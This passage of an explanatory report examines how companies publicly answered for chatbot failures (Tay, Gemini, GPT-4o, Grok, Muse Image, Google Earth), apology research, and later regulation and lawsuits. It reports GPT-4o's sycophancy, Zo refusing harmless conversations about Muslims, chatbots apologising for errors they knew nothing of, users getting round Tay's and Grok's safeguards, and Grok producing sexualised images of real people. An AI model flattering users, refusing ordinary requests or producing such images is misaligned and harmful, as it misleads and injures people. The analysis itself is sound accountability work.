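The descriptions of the fault vary even more. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, its model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Google didn't describe any of Gemini's false pictures. Meta didn't mention consent, which was the whole complaint. For Google Earth, Google mentioned only screenshots that "appear to violate our policies", and Schenck pointed out that it didn't specify the violations or say what its promised "stronger guardrails" would block.

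Microsoft and Google both put some of the blame on users. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The two claims are compatible, since attackers can be at fault for an attack and a company for being unprepared. In the Google Earth statement, Google contrasted professionals who used the tool for "useful purposes" with people who shared the offending screenshots, and accepted no responsibility. Some of the best-known fakes came from journalists and an investigator who were showing what the tool allowed, so Google was partly blaming the people who had found the fault.

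xAI blamed its own obsolete code, but wrote that this code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". Musk had similarly called the chatbot too compliant. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*, the historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content. Engadget supports him, reporting that Grok made some Nazi references without any prompting. The three instructions that xAI blamed also did not include the one it had deliberately added the weekend before, about politically incorrect claims.

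All six statements mention a repair, but Meta's was narrower than many people thought. In Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*, Clara Fulks, who runs a digital literacy consultancy, says there was "a little bit of a misconception about what Meta pulled". Meta had removed the option to tag public accounts. According to Fulks, people could still remix other users' content unless the owner opted out, and Meta had not deleted pictures made while tagging was available. Meta did not respond to Straight Arrow's request for comment.

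Meta also made its statement easy to overlook. According to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*, the company announced the withdrawal only in a note added to its launch post. The note was 76 words long and sat above a long advertisement for Muse Image.

Few of the promises were specific enough to check. Google promised "extensive testing" for Gemini but gave no number of tests and no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it did the testing. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to list their known limitations, which anyone can look for in its release notes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt, but outsiders can only partly check this because at least one of the old instructions had never appeared in the prompt.

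Three companies warned that more failures would follow. Google's warning was the most useful because it recommended Google Search over Gemini for reliable information on current events. Microsoft also used its warning to argue for more public experiments, writing that developers have to try out AI with many people, "often in public forums". xAI instead called Grok's posts an isolated incident, according to The Decoder. But it had already blamed changes to Grok's prompt for incidents in February and May of the same year.

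### Matching the response to the blame

The communication researcher Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory, the best-known theory of how organisations should answer for their failures. It starts from how much the public blames the organisation. People assign more blame if they think the cause was internal and the organisation could have controlled what happened.

The theory sorts crises into three groups by how much blame they attract, and it groups the possible responses in a similar way:

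- In a victim crisis, such as an attack by outsiders, people assign the organisation little blame. It can deny responsibility.
- In an accident, such as a technical error, people assign it some blame. It can play down its role with an excuse or a justification.
- In a preventable crisis, people hold it largely responsible. It should rebuild trust with an apology or compensation.

Chatbot failures are hard to place in these groups. A technical error counts as an accident, but a premature launch is preventable by definition. *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication* (Choi, 2024) argues that AI failures often involve more than a simple defect. A biased system may work exactly as its engineers specified and still treat people unfairly.

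However, the theory depends on what people believe caused the failure, and the company usually knows far more about the cause than they do. It therefore has a motive to describe the failure as a milder kind of crisis than it was. Microsoft presented itself partly as a victim by emphasising an attack on Tay, and xAI presented Grok's posts as an accident by emphasising obsolete code. Both accounts were at least partly true, which makes them more persuasive and harder to correct.

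Prahl and Goh (2021), in *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, reviewed 23 real AI failures, along with the companies' statements and the media coverage that followed. They found that several standard responses could be effective, while others tended to fail. They also noticed companies exploiting uncertainty about who is accountable for what an AI system does. One way they do this is "mirroring", in which a company blames the failure on the public's misuse of the technology. Google's statement on Google Earth is a mild example.

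A review of real cases can't show what effect each response had, because a company that has done something indefensible may be more likely to deny it, and the press would treat it harshly whatever it said. Media coverage is also only a rough guide to what customers think.

*Rethinking Crisis Response* (Yang and Chuenterawong, 2025) uses researcher William Benoit's more detailed list of responses. An organisation can deny the offence, evade responsibility for it, make it seem less offensive, correct it, or accept responsibility and ask for forgiveness. Most of the six statements combine several of these. Meta evaded some responsibility by stressing its good intentions. Google tried to make the Google Earth failure seem less serious by noting that the fakes carried watermarks and did not appear on other people's maps. None of the companies asked for forgiveness, the response Benoit recommends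 most.

The same study compared 40 American and 40 Korean corporate apologies. American companies more often evaded responsibility or played down the offence, while Korean companies more often promised corrective action, tried to please customers or stressed their sincerity. No company denied what it had done, but this is weak evidence of how common denial is, because Yang and Chuenterawong collected only statements of more than five sentences that contained a word such as "sorry" or "regret". OpenAI's post on GPT-4o and the statements on Muse Image and Google Earth would not have qualified.

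The law may explain some of this reluctance. In the United States, people may take an apology as an admission of legal liability, so companies fear that it will help someone sue them. Korean companies often apologise whether or not they are at fault, according to earlier research that Yang and Chuenterawong summarise. This difference is awkward for a company that publishes one statement worldwide, because readers may take it as an admission of guilt in one country and as a courtesy in another.

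### What experiments have measured

In an experiment, researchers can separate the effect of a company's response from the seriousness of the failure by showing different people different responses to the same event. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of companies that blame their users.

The first study asked 58 Americans to read a newspaper report on a service company's failed chatbot, followed by the company's reply. They disagreed about who was responsible. A company that uses mirroring takes advantage of this uncertainty, because it can shift the blame more easily when nobody is sure who is at fault.

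In the second study, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the users. Each person then read a reply in which the airline denied responsibility and blamed users, with or without expressing empathy for them. Participants rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

| Whom the news story blamed | Reputation after denial with empathy | Reputation after denial without empathy |
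|---|---|---|
| Users | 4.28 | 3.96 |
| The airline, the chatbot or its developers | 4.29 | 3.46 |

Expressing empathy added about 0.3 points when the news story had also blamed users, and about 0.8 points when it had blamed someone else. A denial without empathy did worst when it contradicted the story people had just read.

Both replies denied blame, so the experiment doesn't show whether an apology would have done better than a polite denial. It also had no group that read no reply, and the researchers reported no ratings from before the failure. Even the better score is barely above 4, the middle of the scale.

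Choi did compare apologies with denials, and also with excuses. She told 532 Americans about an invented company, Hexxa, whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. In the denial, Hexxa said it had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. In the excuse, it said the results did not reflect its values and that it had not meant to discriminate. In the apology, it admitted the problem and promised to work on a solution. Choi also varied how much concern Hexxa expressed for the people affected. The table gives Hexxa's average reputation score afterwards, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

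| Response | No message of concern | Weak message | Strong message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3.81 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Excuse | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.44 |
| Apology | 4.28 | 4.82 | 5.93 |

Averaged over the three kinds of message, the apology scored 5.02, the excuse 4.15 and the denial 3.83. The difference between the excuse and the denial could be due to chance.

An apology without a message of concern was much less effective. It scored 0.47 points higher than a denial, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two may still differ, because with about 60 people in each group, Choi would have missed a real difference of that size roughly half the time.

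The strong message turned a modest result into a very good one. In that message, Hexxa apologized, put doing right by the victims ahead of its legal obligations, and set out plans to prevent the problem from happening again. The score of 5.93 therefore reflects both the apology and the plan, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Hexxa's reputation was also better after the apology than before the scandal, when the same people had rated it 4.03. A company that discriminates against women and then apologises should not expect to gain a point. Participants knew almost nothing about Hexxa at first, so they gave it a neutral rating, and the apology was among the first things they learned about its character. People already have opinions about Google and Microsoft, and one statement will probably change those opinions much less.

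Empathy clearly helped the airline's denial in one experiment but did not help Hexxa's in the other, where the denial scored 3.81 without a message of concern and 3.78 with a strong one. One possible reason is that the airline accepted that its chatbot had failed and disputed only who was to blame, whereas Hexxa disputed the facts. Expressing deep concern for the victims of something you say never happened may sound absurd. Another possible reason is that discrimination is more serious than most chatbot errors. Researchers would have to test both kinds of denial on the same failure to find out which difference matters.

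Neither experiment included a long technical explanation like OpenAI's, so the results don't show whether its detail helped or hurt the company. Participants also rated the companies immediately after reading one complete statement. Real customers are more likely to see a headline than the full statement, and they may judge the company months later by whether the product works.

### When the chatbot apologises

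xAI posted its apology on Grok's own account on X. According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it was the chatbot that had apologised. The mistake is understandable, because xAI's staff and its chatbot both write on that account.

The first response, on the evening of 8 July, referred to "recent posts made by Grok", as Michigan Public reports, so a person at the company evidently wrote it. The full apology followed late on Friday 11 July. Afterwards the account told a user that a bug had turned "me into an unwitting echo for extremist posts". Grok almost certainly generated that reply, since it answers users from that account. All three messages appeared under the same name and picture, so readers can't easily tell which ones came from somebody who investigated the fault.

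Chatbots will readily apologise for things they have no information about. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe opening a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and that their trust was important to it, though they had not yet told it what the question was. In another example, a user asked Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, and it blamed a "subconscious bias on my part", which is the kind of explanation a person might give rather than a diagnosis of the error.

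Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't really apologise. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology, which include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it, committing to change and feeling appropriate emotions. Smith treats the list as an ideal, and a sincere apology can lack some of the features. A recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold lacks nearly all of them, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is little better.

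They then give three arguments for the stronger conclusion:

- To apologise is to do something, as a judge does when giving a verdict, and this takes more than producing the right words. The speaker needs intentions and beliefs about itself, which chatbots lack.
- An apology repairs a relationship between parties who can hold each other to account. A chatbot can't make a credible commitment to behave better, and it will often apologise to anyone who complains, even without good reason.
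- Pretending doesn't help. If we treat a chatbot's statement about the weather as if someone had asserted it, we may still learn about the weather. If we treat its apology as sincere, we only imagine things about the chatbot.

The first argument is the most open to dispute. Two other philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, think language models probably have states somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues cite them and reply that an apology would still require beliefs about oneself and the social standing to apologise. Part of the second argument is out of date. They point out that many chatbots forget a conversation once it ends, but products such as ChatGPT can now draw on earlier ones.

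A company has no feelings of guilt either, but it can pay compensation, dismiss a manager or change how it approves launches. Grok can't make comparable commitments, because xAI can rewrite its instructions overnight. For a failed launch, this is the most important difference, whether or not chatbots have beliefs.

Users seem to understand this fairly well. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a study by the same three philosophers, IBM researchers and others, asked 162 people how far chatbots control and are responsible for what they do. The average answer was 2.53 out of 7. Many described a chatbot as just code, and others said that the people behind it were responsible.

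The main part of that study compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a simple "sorry", an explanation of the error, and an expression of empathy. Participants chose between two at a time after the chatbot had invented a citation, got a reservation time wrong, or suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving.

Overall, participants preferred the explanation and liked the bare apology least. After the biased career advice, however, they preferred empathy. The explanation in that case was that the chatbot had picked up stereotypes from its training data, which some participants saw as excusing the sexism or shifting the blame. For the invented citation, none of the differences was statistically significant.

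These results concern small errors that the chatbot corrected at once, and they show which apology people preferred, not whether it restored their trust. Still, they suggest that xAI's explanation, which blamed obsolete code, may satisfy an engineer but could easily sound like an excuse to someone Grok insulted for having a Jewish surname. A company can reduce that risk by acknowledging the harm before explaining the cause.

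### Restoring a reputation and informing the public

If Choi's results carry over to real companies, Microsoft's statement was the best of the six at restoring a reputation. The company apologised, recognised that the tweets had hurt people, accepted responsibility and set a condition for bringing Tay back. The statement's only weakness was the prominence it gave to the attackers. Raghavan's statement for Google had most of the same elements but expressed less concern for anyone offended. xAI apologised emphatically and then wrote mostly about software. OpenAI never apologised, but it acknowledged how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice and gave the most detailed plan.

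By the same standard, Meta's statement and Google's on Google Earth were poor, but they may still have served the companies well. Each announced the removal of the feature people were complaining about, which left less to argue over. Fulks thought the withdrawal had helped Meta in the press by moving attention from the whole image generator to one part of it. Nobody has published a measurement of how any of the six statements changed people's opinions, so this ranking is only an educated guess.

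It is easier to judge how much people learned from the statements. A good test is whether a competitor could use a statement to avoid the same fault.

Other companies could learn the most from OpenAI's post, which shows the need to measure flattery before each release, be wary of training on users' approval, and take testers' doubts seriously even when A/B tests look good. xAI's apology is the next most useful. By quoting the faulty instructions, xAI warned other companies about telling a chatbot to match the tone of a public thread, but it did not mention its own deliberate changes.

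A competitor could learn from Google's statement on Gemini to test requests for historical scenes, but not whether to look for the fault in the model's training or in a hidden instruction. Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability in Tay. This secrecy protected very little, because Tay was already offline and the "repeat after me" trick had been widely seen on Twitter. Secrecy can be justified when a security hole is still open, since describing it helps attackers.

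Meta had no technical fault to explain, but it could have told people why it had included every public account by default and what would happen to the pictures already made of them. A competitor would learn almost nothing from Google's statement on Google Earth, because Google didn't say what its filters were supposed to stop or why they had failed.

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's missing test for flattery comes from the company's own post, which gave critics plenty to use against it, whereas Google's 85 words on Google Earth gave them very little. A company that cares only about its reputation may therefore prefer to say less, unless customers or regulators penalise silence.

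A company can also publish a first explanation before it knows everything. Just after the rollback, OpenAI published a short explanation that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", and it followed with the detailed post within days. This order is sensible because users need to know at once that the company has changed the product, while a reliable account of the cause takes longer. The first notice should include a date for the second, so that people can tell if it never comes.

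A company can use complaints to improve its second statement. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that blaming an AI system can protect the engineers and executives who made the decisions. But they also think companies should study the public's blame as evidence of what went wrong, instead of treating it as a communications problem. They distinguish three kinds of blame. Some people are confused about how the system works, which calls for a better explanation. Others feel that it has taken a decision away from them, which calls for giving them back control. Others think it has done something morally unacceptable, and a technical repair alone won't satisfy them.

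Many complaints about Muse Image were of the second kind, because Meta had let strangers use people's photographs without asking those people first. Removing the tagging option addressed part of that complaint. If Fulks is right that remixing stayed on by default, Meta removed the best-known example of the problem but kept the policy behind it.

Google could have written a much better statement about Google Earth without making it much longer. It could have apologised for releasing a tool that made realistic false pictures of real places, admitted that its filters had let through images of bombed hospitals and burning oil terminals, and disclosed whether anyone had tested such requests. It could also have promised to let outside investigators try the next version before launch, and they could then have told the public whether Google kept that promise.

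## After the apology: whether fixes last and who enforces them

A company's later products show whether it kept the promises in its apology. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all worked on the faults that had embarrassed them, though no regulator required it. With Grok's image editing, however, regulators in several countries intervened within weeks.

### Tay's return and its cautious successor

Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March 2016, Tay was posting on Twitter again. It posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then repeatedly replied to users that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft made the account private and explained that staff had inadvertently activated Tay during testing. The company was evidently working on a repair, but it had left the test version connected to a public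 account.

Tay never officially returned. In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which was designed to avoid politics and religion. But BuzzFeed News reported in July 2017 that Zo had called the Quran "very violent", and a year later Stuart-Ulin complained in Quartz that it also shut down harmless conversations in which somebody mentioned being Muslim. Still, Zo ran until 2019 without a scandal on Tay's scale. Microsoft had fixed the worst of the problem, but it did so by making the chatbot less useful to talk to.

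### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had expected to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within a few weeks, but it took six months. The feature returned on 28 August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users writing in English. Google still blocked pictures of children and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

No scandal about false historical pictures has followed on the same scale, but later tests found the bias that Google had originally set out to correct. The 2026 audit *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested one Google model and one OpenAI model with four prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. More than 96% of the people in the resulting 3,200 pictures looked white. In December 2025 The Guardian repeatedly asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for a picture of a volunteer helping children in Africa, and almost every result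 showed a white woman surrounded by Black children.

Four prompts are a narrow test, and The Guardian chose a request likely to produce a stereotype. But one would expect these results if Google had mostly removed its correction without teaching the model when to apply it. Google hasn't explained what it changed.

### OpenAI's tests for flattery

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour. The system card for GPT-5, a safety report that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy test. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements of real use, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

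OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes a similar score less trustworthy as a test, just as training on users' approval had weakened the A/B test of GPT-4o. The system card also doesn't specify a score that would have stopped the launch, so outsiders can confirm that OpenAI measures sycophancy but not that a bad result would block a release.

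A company has less reason to keep fixing a fault that its customers enjoy, and some ChatGPT users wanted the old behaviour back. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained that the new model was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback.

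### Grok's image editing, December 2025 to January 2026

When someone uses an AI product to make a sexualised picture of a stranger, the person in the picture often isn't the company's customer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how Grok came to make such pictures. Grok's account on X had been able to edit images since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an editing button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon produced enormous numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children.

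| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | X and xAI became aware of the pictures and began a crisis response |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X and demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 January | xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying users, and tried to block sexualised pictures of real people there |
| 9 January | X and xAI replied to Ofcom |
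| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | xAI extended the block to Grok's app and website and to the chatbot inside X, for all users |

The limit to paying users was a weak remedy. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a paywall changes who can request an edit, but not which edits the tool should allow. The restrictions of 14 January addressed the output itself, but Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* reports that xAI said it was blocking pictures of people in skimpy clothing only where they were illegal, without naming the places.

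The dates suggest that regulators hastened the change. xAI had known about the pictures for eight days when Ofcom wrote to X, and it introduced the paywall three days later. It imposed the broader block two days after the formal investigation began. But Ofcom (2026) was not the only source of pressure. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily banned Grok, France and Italy had opened inquiries, and the press was publishing new examples every day. Nobody outside xAI can say which of these mattered most.

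### How many pictures, and how well the limits worked

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok had generated. From this sample, the group estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised pictures between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

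The second figure must rest on about 100 pictures in the sample, since 23,000 is 0.5% of 4.6 million. Sampling error alone could therefore put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting mistakes about a person's age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents an uncertain estimate as a minimum. The Canadian commissioner cites another estimate, of 1.8 million sexualised images in total, but took no position on the exact number.

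Complaints would have given a very different impression. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts with illegal or non-consensual sexual images after reports from users in Canada. That number includes only what people reported, so it is a poor measure of how many Canadians Grok had harmed.

The restrictions reduced the share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that share to be over half in the last week of December but only about 10% on 13 and 14 January. X later told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations involving unwanted sexual content. The commissioner replied that nobody could judge this without knowing the original number, and that xAI had supplied no figures for Grok's own app and website.

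The restrictions did not end the problem either. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit material was still on the platform. Oregon's lawsuit also cites later tests in which Grok produced sexualised images in some circumstances.

### Risk assessments that missed the risk

X and xAI had assessed Grok's risks before the scandal. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, X had carried out a privacy assessment of the image model it introduced in December 2024, but didn't update the assessment for that model's replacement until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general and foreseen that someone might use it for sexual exploitation. It rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, partly because it limited how many requests people could make without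 logging in.

xAI had made no separate assessment of Grok's account on X, which it regarded as just another way to reach the same service. This was the crucial mistake. A picture made in Grok's app stays private unless the user shares it, whereas Grok's account posted the result in a public thread, where other users could see it and copy the idea.

Europe's rules left a similar gap. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle read X's three annual reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

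The commissioner concluded that the companies could have built in strong safeguards before launch at a comparable cost. The report includes no cost figures, but the conclusion is plausible, since xAI introduced its main restrictions within three weeks of adding the button. The launch was premature. In a statement, Pennsylvania's attorney general called the misuse "all too predictable," and a delay would only have made users wait for a convenient way to edit pictures. But the failure may have been partly one of design as well as haste, since Oregon alleges that xAI promoted Grok's "spicy" mode to distinguish it from competitors.

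### What the investigations have achieved

By early December 2026, almost eleven months after Ofcom opened its case, none of the main investigations had led to a fine.

| Authority | Possible penalty | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | No provisional finding |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | None | Found in June that both companies had broken privacy law |
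| European Commission | Fines under the Digital Services Act | Investigation open since 26 January |
| Oregon and Virginia | Up to $25,000 (Oregon) or $2,500 (Virginia) per wilful violation | Sued on 23 November |

Ofcom is slow partly because it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it can impose a fine. The Online Safety Act also has a large gap. Ofcom explained in February that the Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate Grok's separate app for creating illegal images, although it could investigate their spread on X.

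In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that Ofcom had found some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and that X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. An investigation can therefore improve a product without a penalty, although this fault had little to do with Grok's pictures.

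Canada reached a conclusion sooner but has less power to enforce it, because its privacy commissioner can't issue orders under current law. The commissioner advised the companies to suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked, but the companies declined. They did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The complaint was still unresolved when the findings appeared.

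The American suits could be more expensive. Oregon and Virginia have sued X and Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The total would depend on what the courts count as one violation. A thousand wilful violations would cost at most $25 million in Oregon and $2.5 million in Virginia. Both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate protection was itself unlawful, and that the failings included a lack of proper red teaming before release. SpaceX's AI division replied that people had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

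### Who answers for a chatbot

In the Canadian investigation, X and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

Air Canada had already tried a stranger way of passing on responsibility for its chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles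 small claims online.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

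Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care but didn't take it, so the chatbot gave him false information, and he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded him 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it would not have helped with most of the failures in this history. Nobody lost money by relying on Tay's insults or Gemini's image of a pope, for example. The decision's reasoning best fits cases where a company's chatbot misstates the company's own terms.

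American courts have been less consistent. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI warned users that the chatbot made mistakes. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product that could have a defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame.

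These cases give companies a reason to warn users. But a warning protects only people who read it and can act on it, which the women in Grok's pictures could not do.

### App stores as enforcers

An app store can remove a product much faster than a court can ban it. Apple decides which apps people can easily install on an iPhone, and Google has similar power over most Android phones outside China. In November 2026, Apple removed Talkie, a companion chatbot app from the Chinese company MiniMax.

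Removal from an app store cuts off new users at once, and the store doesn't have to prove a violation in court first. But the app usually stays on phones that already have it, and people can still use a chatbot through a website. Removing X would also have cut off new users who only wanted to read the news.

Apple and Google also have commercial reasons to enforce their app store rules unevenly. On 9 January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the sexualised pictures, but both apps stayed. A small developer can't expect the same patience. Neither company is a neutral judge of AI products, since both have had to withdraw their own faulty AI features.

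### Testing the new laws on the old cases

Several governments have passed AI laws since Tay, but most of them concern much larger disasters than an embarrassing chatbot.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and requires the largest of them to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

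The EU's AI Act is broader. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are AI, and AI-generated pictures have had to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice for them lists harmful manipulation as one.

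The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

| Rule | Tay | Gemini's historical pictures | GPT-4o's flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
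| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, the model was far too small | No, not a catastrophic risk | No, not a catastrophic risk |
| EU AI Act | Only the duty to say it was AI, which users knew | Only the duty to mark the pictures | Perhaps, as manipulation |
| Audits promised for December 2026 | No, Microsoft isn't among the six | Unclear | Unclear |

GPT-4o's flattery is the hardest case. Flattery could seriously harm more than 50 ChatGPT users, but it would harm each one separately and in a way that SB 53 doesn't list. The EU's code mainly addresses deliberate or strategic manipulation, but OpenAI produced the flattery by accident. An auditor might ask OpenAI to show that a high sycophancy score would block a launch, but only if the audit covers more than catastrophic risks.

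Labelling would have made little difference in these cases, just as watermarks did not save Google Earth's image tool.

Grok would have faced a much stricter rule later in 2026. Lawyers told Reuters that in January the AI Act contained nothing specific about nude pictures of adults. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed a ban in March, and Parliament did the same. The ban took effect on 2 December. It covers tools made to create sexual pictures of people without their consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that it also covers systems put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against such use. A company can therefore break the law by releasing a general image editor without adequate safeguards. The ban's strictness will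 depend on what courts accept as reasonable.

### The case for and against wider rules

Supporters of wider rules can point out that the people hurt by a premature launch often have no way to punish the company. A dissatisfied user can switch to another chatbot, but someone shown in a fake picture may never have been a customer. Penalties that arrive a year later also do little to change when a company launches, especially if it expects to settle. Laws against misleading consumers mainly apply to companies that have made promises. If Oregon loses its argument that an unsafe launch is unlawful in itself, a company might reduce its legal risk by promising less.

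Some laws already cover harms short of catastrophe. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

The best argument against a general rule is that ordinary faults are hard to define. An official can count deaths or dollars after a disaster, but policing Gemini would mean deciding how varied a picture of football players should be, and policing Grok's political answers would mean deciding which claims were too far to the right. Even people who disliked those answers might not want a government to make that decision. Requiring a licence for every update would also delay useful repairs and burden a small firm like Scatter Lab more than Google.

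Requiring companies to assess risks may not help much either, since X and xAI had assessed theirs and rated them low. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new provisions or should vigorously enforce the ones it has. X's reports support the case for enforcement, because the company should already have assessed Grok under existing EU law. Britain's experience suggests new provisions are needed, because existing law did not let Ofcom pursue images made in Grok's own app.

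A duty to test makes most sense where the output is clearly illegal or harms people who never chose to use the product. Sexualised pictures of real people meet both conditions. Gemini's images of popes meet neither, and public ridicule dealt with them in two days. GPT-4o is an intermediate case, because its users chose the product but could not easily see what was wrong with it. In such cases, a law could require companies to test for known faults and disclose the results without letting officials decide what a chatbot should say. OpenAI already publishes a sycophancy score, so the main new requirement would be a limit on that score beyond which it could not launch a model.
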